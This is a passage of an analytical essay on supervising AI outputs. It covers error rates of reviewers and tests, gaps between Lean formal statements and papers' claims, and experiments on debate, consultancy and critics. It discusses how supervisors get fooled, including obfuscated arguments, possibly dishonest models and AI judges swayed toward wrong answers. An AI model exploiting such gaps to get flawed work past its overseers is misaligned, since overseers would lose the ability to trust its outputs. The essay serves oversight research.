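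Li and Cai's checked labels come from items drawn at random, which is a problem when the hard items are rare. They divide the items into groups and assume that nothing is known about a group until someone checks an item from it. Without noise, the worst-case extra error is then

Σ *pB*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ

where the sum runs over the groups, *p* is a group's share of the items and *B* is the largest true score possible in it. The last factor is the chance that *n* random checks miss the group altogether. For a group that makes up 1% of the items, that chance is still 37% after 100 checks. More unlabelled data doesn't help with a group that nobody has checked.

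### When the experts and tests are wrong too

All of this assumes that the checks are correct, but the people and programs that do them can also fail on hard items. The physicists who wrote the answers for Chandra and colleagues are one example.

Suppose the auditor is wrong about 10% of hard claims. Under Reading A, an auditor who checked ten claims of the 60% kind would judge nine true on average, and would judge all ten true only 35% of the time. Under Reading C, the auditor would judge about six true. A mixed result therefore no longer rules out Reading A, although the two readings still predict clearly different numbers.

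The problem is much worse if the same claims mislead both the auditor and the reviewer. If Reading B is correct and the auditor also accepts 60% of these false claims, about six of the ten checks will come out as "true". Accurate checks would give the same result under Reading C, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that some of the claims are true.

For computer programs, the usual check is a set of tests, each of which compares the program's output with the expected one. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests will miss it 90% of the time, and a reviewer would probably also find such a rare bug hard to notice.

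Tests can also require something that the task didn't specify. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI models argue about whether programs were correct. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the arguments exposed mismatches between the tests and the written specifications, and the researchers used the arguments to build a corrected version of the benchmark. They conclude that tests, judges and critics complement each other when the tests capture only part of the task's goal.

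### What a formal proof confirms

Mathematics has the strictest check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model on unsolved mathematics problems. It withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematics blog Xena.

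Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the paper is about. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A learner that treated the main theorem's label as checked whenever there was Lean code would be accepting an unchecked label for about 13% of these theorems.

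A formal statement can also differ subtly from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, because the statement is false. If a statement were true but weaker than intended, Lean would accept a valid proof of it, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

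A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake in those two lines. The comparison gets harder as the mathematics gets more advanced, because the statement depends on definitions that people may not have checked. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The crucial definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, take up about 5,600 lines. As of November 2026, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

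So the risk of a wrong check can rise with difficulty even when the computer makes no mistakes. Still, the author calls Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. The author has no reason to think that the OpenAI papers would fail a closer comparison, but people have not yet done one systematically.

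The program that checks the proofs can also have faults. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents found vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, the part that verifies each step. His team responded with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. The software used to build and run con-leche could still have bugs, so another kernel repeats its algorithm in a different programming language, Rust.

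The kernels are like several judges of the same item, and we have good reason to expect their mistakes to be independent. As de Moura argues, the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. But every kernel receives the same formal statement, and if that statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, they will all accept its proof.

### What help for the supervisor has to achieve

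Checks of any kind often take too much time or money to use on more than a sample. Helping the supervisor can improve all the labels, but how much the learner benefits depends on how it uses them.

For the learner's best guesses on hard items to be correct, the supervisor's error rate on those items has to fall below one half. Suppose Reading B is correct and help lowers the reviewer's error rate on hard claims from 60% to 55%. A learner that follows the majority verdict still gets all 200 hard claims wrong. If the rate falls to 45%, the learner gets all 200 right, given enough labels. When mistakes are one-sided, the error rate has to be below one half on sound work and also on flawed work.

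The standard estimators require something stricter, namely equal error rates on easy and hard items. Suppose Reading A is correct and help lowers the error rate on hard claims from 40% to 10%, while the rate on easy claims stays at 2%. The estimators still apply the 2% rate to everything, so they give hard true claims a probability of

(0.90 − 0.02) / 0.96 ≈ 0.92

This is much closer to the truth than the earlier 60%, even though the assumption of a single error rate is still false.

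### Debates with human judges

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

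Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which the model argued for the false statement half the time, made them more confident but no more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The debate result is weaker evidence of a move from Reading B to Reading A than the headline figures suggest. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, for which the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy could still be one half. The condition for best guesses applies to each kind of item, and an average of 58% could combine statements that most judges got right with others that most got wrong. The judges began below one half partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without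 having experts in each field verify them.

If debate brings judges' accuracy above one half, voting should help further, and it did. The accuracy of the judges' majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Judges' confidence after the debate also helped indicate whether they were right. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the debate and discussion groups. A learner could select labels by confidence, but it would keep fewer of them. At a threshold of 85%, only 28% were left.

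There is little evidence on whether debate makes error rates more equal. Judges who were unsure beforehand gained about 4 points more than confident ones, which would narrow the gap between items that felt hard and those that felt easy. But the difference could be due to chance.

An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19 had a similar result with a smaller gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

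Consultancy can look bad in comparisons like these because the consultant often has to defend a false answer. A fairer alternative is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it considers correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges with extra assistance did no better overall than judges who used open consultancy. According to the paper, no published test known at the time had shown any oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. However, open consultancy works well when the model is accurate and tries to be helpful, and an overseer who doubts the model's honesty can't assume either condition holds.

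### Critics and weaker AI judges

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline, with AI models as judges. In their form of debate, one model answers a problem and argues for its answer, and a second copy critiques the answer and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check the verdicts against tests or a hidden solution.

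The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with open consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones.

| Problems | Model answering and criticising | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
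| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate helped on the logic puzzles even though the judges could solve few of them, which is encouraging for the oversight of hard tasks. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the three successful pairs, but not in the other two. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this advantage as a hypothesis for why debate succeeded, and they can't fully separate its effect from that of differences in general ability.

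The judge must also check the critic's objection, but having a critic can make a judge less careful. In the successful pairs, judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct answers about as often. A lenient supervisor needs this kind of correction, but it may be too small. A reviewer who accepts 60% of hard flawed work would still accept at least 50% after a reduction of that size, so rejection would still not be the majority verdict.

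Helping the judge also does not necessarily make error rates equal. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The assisted judge had in effect taken on the critic's ability and probably many of its mistakes, most of which were approvals of wrong answers. The supervisor's errors then depend on what is hard for the critic instead of the judge.

Such help can be brief. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

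### When help makes judgements worse

Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges, and the results were much less encouraging than for people. When the models were not prompted about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

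In another experiment, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while those with a true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate therefore widened the gap between the two groups' error rates and pushed the accuracy of the usually wrong judges further below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but that is still far too low for their majority verdict to be right. These judges may have been following the instruction to argue from a given point of view, so they are an imperfect model of a person who is honestly mistaken.

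Discussion between AI judges could also favour the wrong side. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The tendency reversed in panels of different models, where lone judges gave up the correct answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it 25.8% of the time. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

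Debate is based on the idea that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Carro and colleagues note that their results from panels of identical judges could challenge this idea, since the majority view tended to win whether or not it was correct.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

A third form of help is to divide a hard judgement into easy ones. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and is sound only if every step is correct. A reviewer judges each step separately, errs on 2% of them, and makes these mistakes independently. The chance that the reviewer accepts a sound argument is

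0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

and the chance of accepting an argument with one bad step is

0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 1.4%

The reviewer therefore rejects 33% of sound arguments and accepts 1.4% of flawed ones. Both error rates are below 50%, so majority verdicts would be right even if the same reviewer were usually wrong when judging such arguments as a whole.

The error rates still vary with the length of the argument. With 35 steps, the reviewer rejects just over half of all sound arguments, so the majority verdict on them is wrong. If three reviewers vote on each step and err independently, the error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and they reject only about 4% of sound arguments with 35 steps. Voting doesn't help with a step that misleads all three reviewers.

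The calculation also assumes that every step is as easy to judge as an easy claim. Some arguments may be persuasive as a whole without containing any step that a judge can easily evaluate. Debate theorists call these obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break vague judgements, such as whether an experiment is well designed, into smaller claims that a judge can handle, but their experiments don't test this. A formal proof has steps so small that a machine can check them, though people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

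### Measuring whether the help works

Before using debate to label training data, Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on the intended tasks. This requires true labels for those tasks. If only easy tasks have them, the overseer can measure whether the critic helps on those tasks but has to assume that it also helps on hard ones. Using the trust functions described earlier requires a similar assumption when their checked labels come from other questions.

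Testing the assisted supervisor directly on hard items can take many checks. In the claims example, one check was enough to show whether the reviewer was usually right about a kind of claim, because under Readings A and B all claims of that kind have the same answer. But if the items are varied and the assisted supervisor is wrong about 42% of them, as the human judges were after debate, it takes about 170 checks to put the error rate two standard errors below one half. Even then, that rate is an average, and the supervisor may still be usually wrong about some kinds of item in the set.
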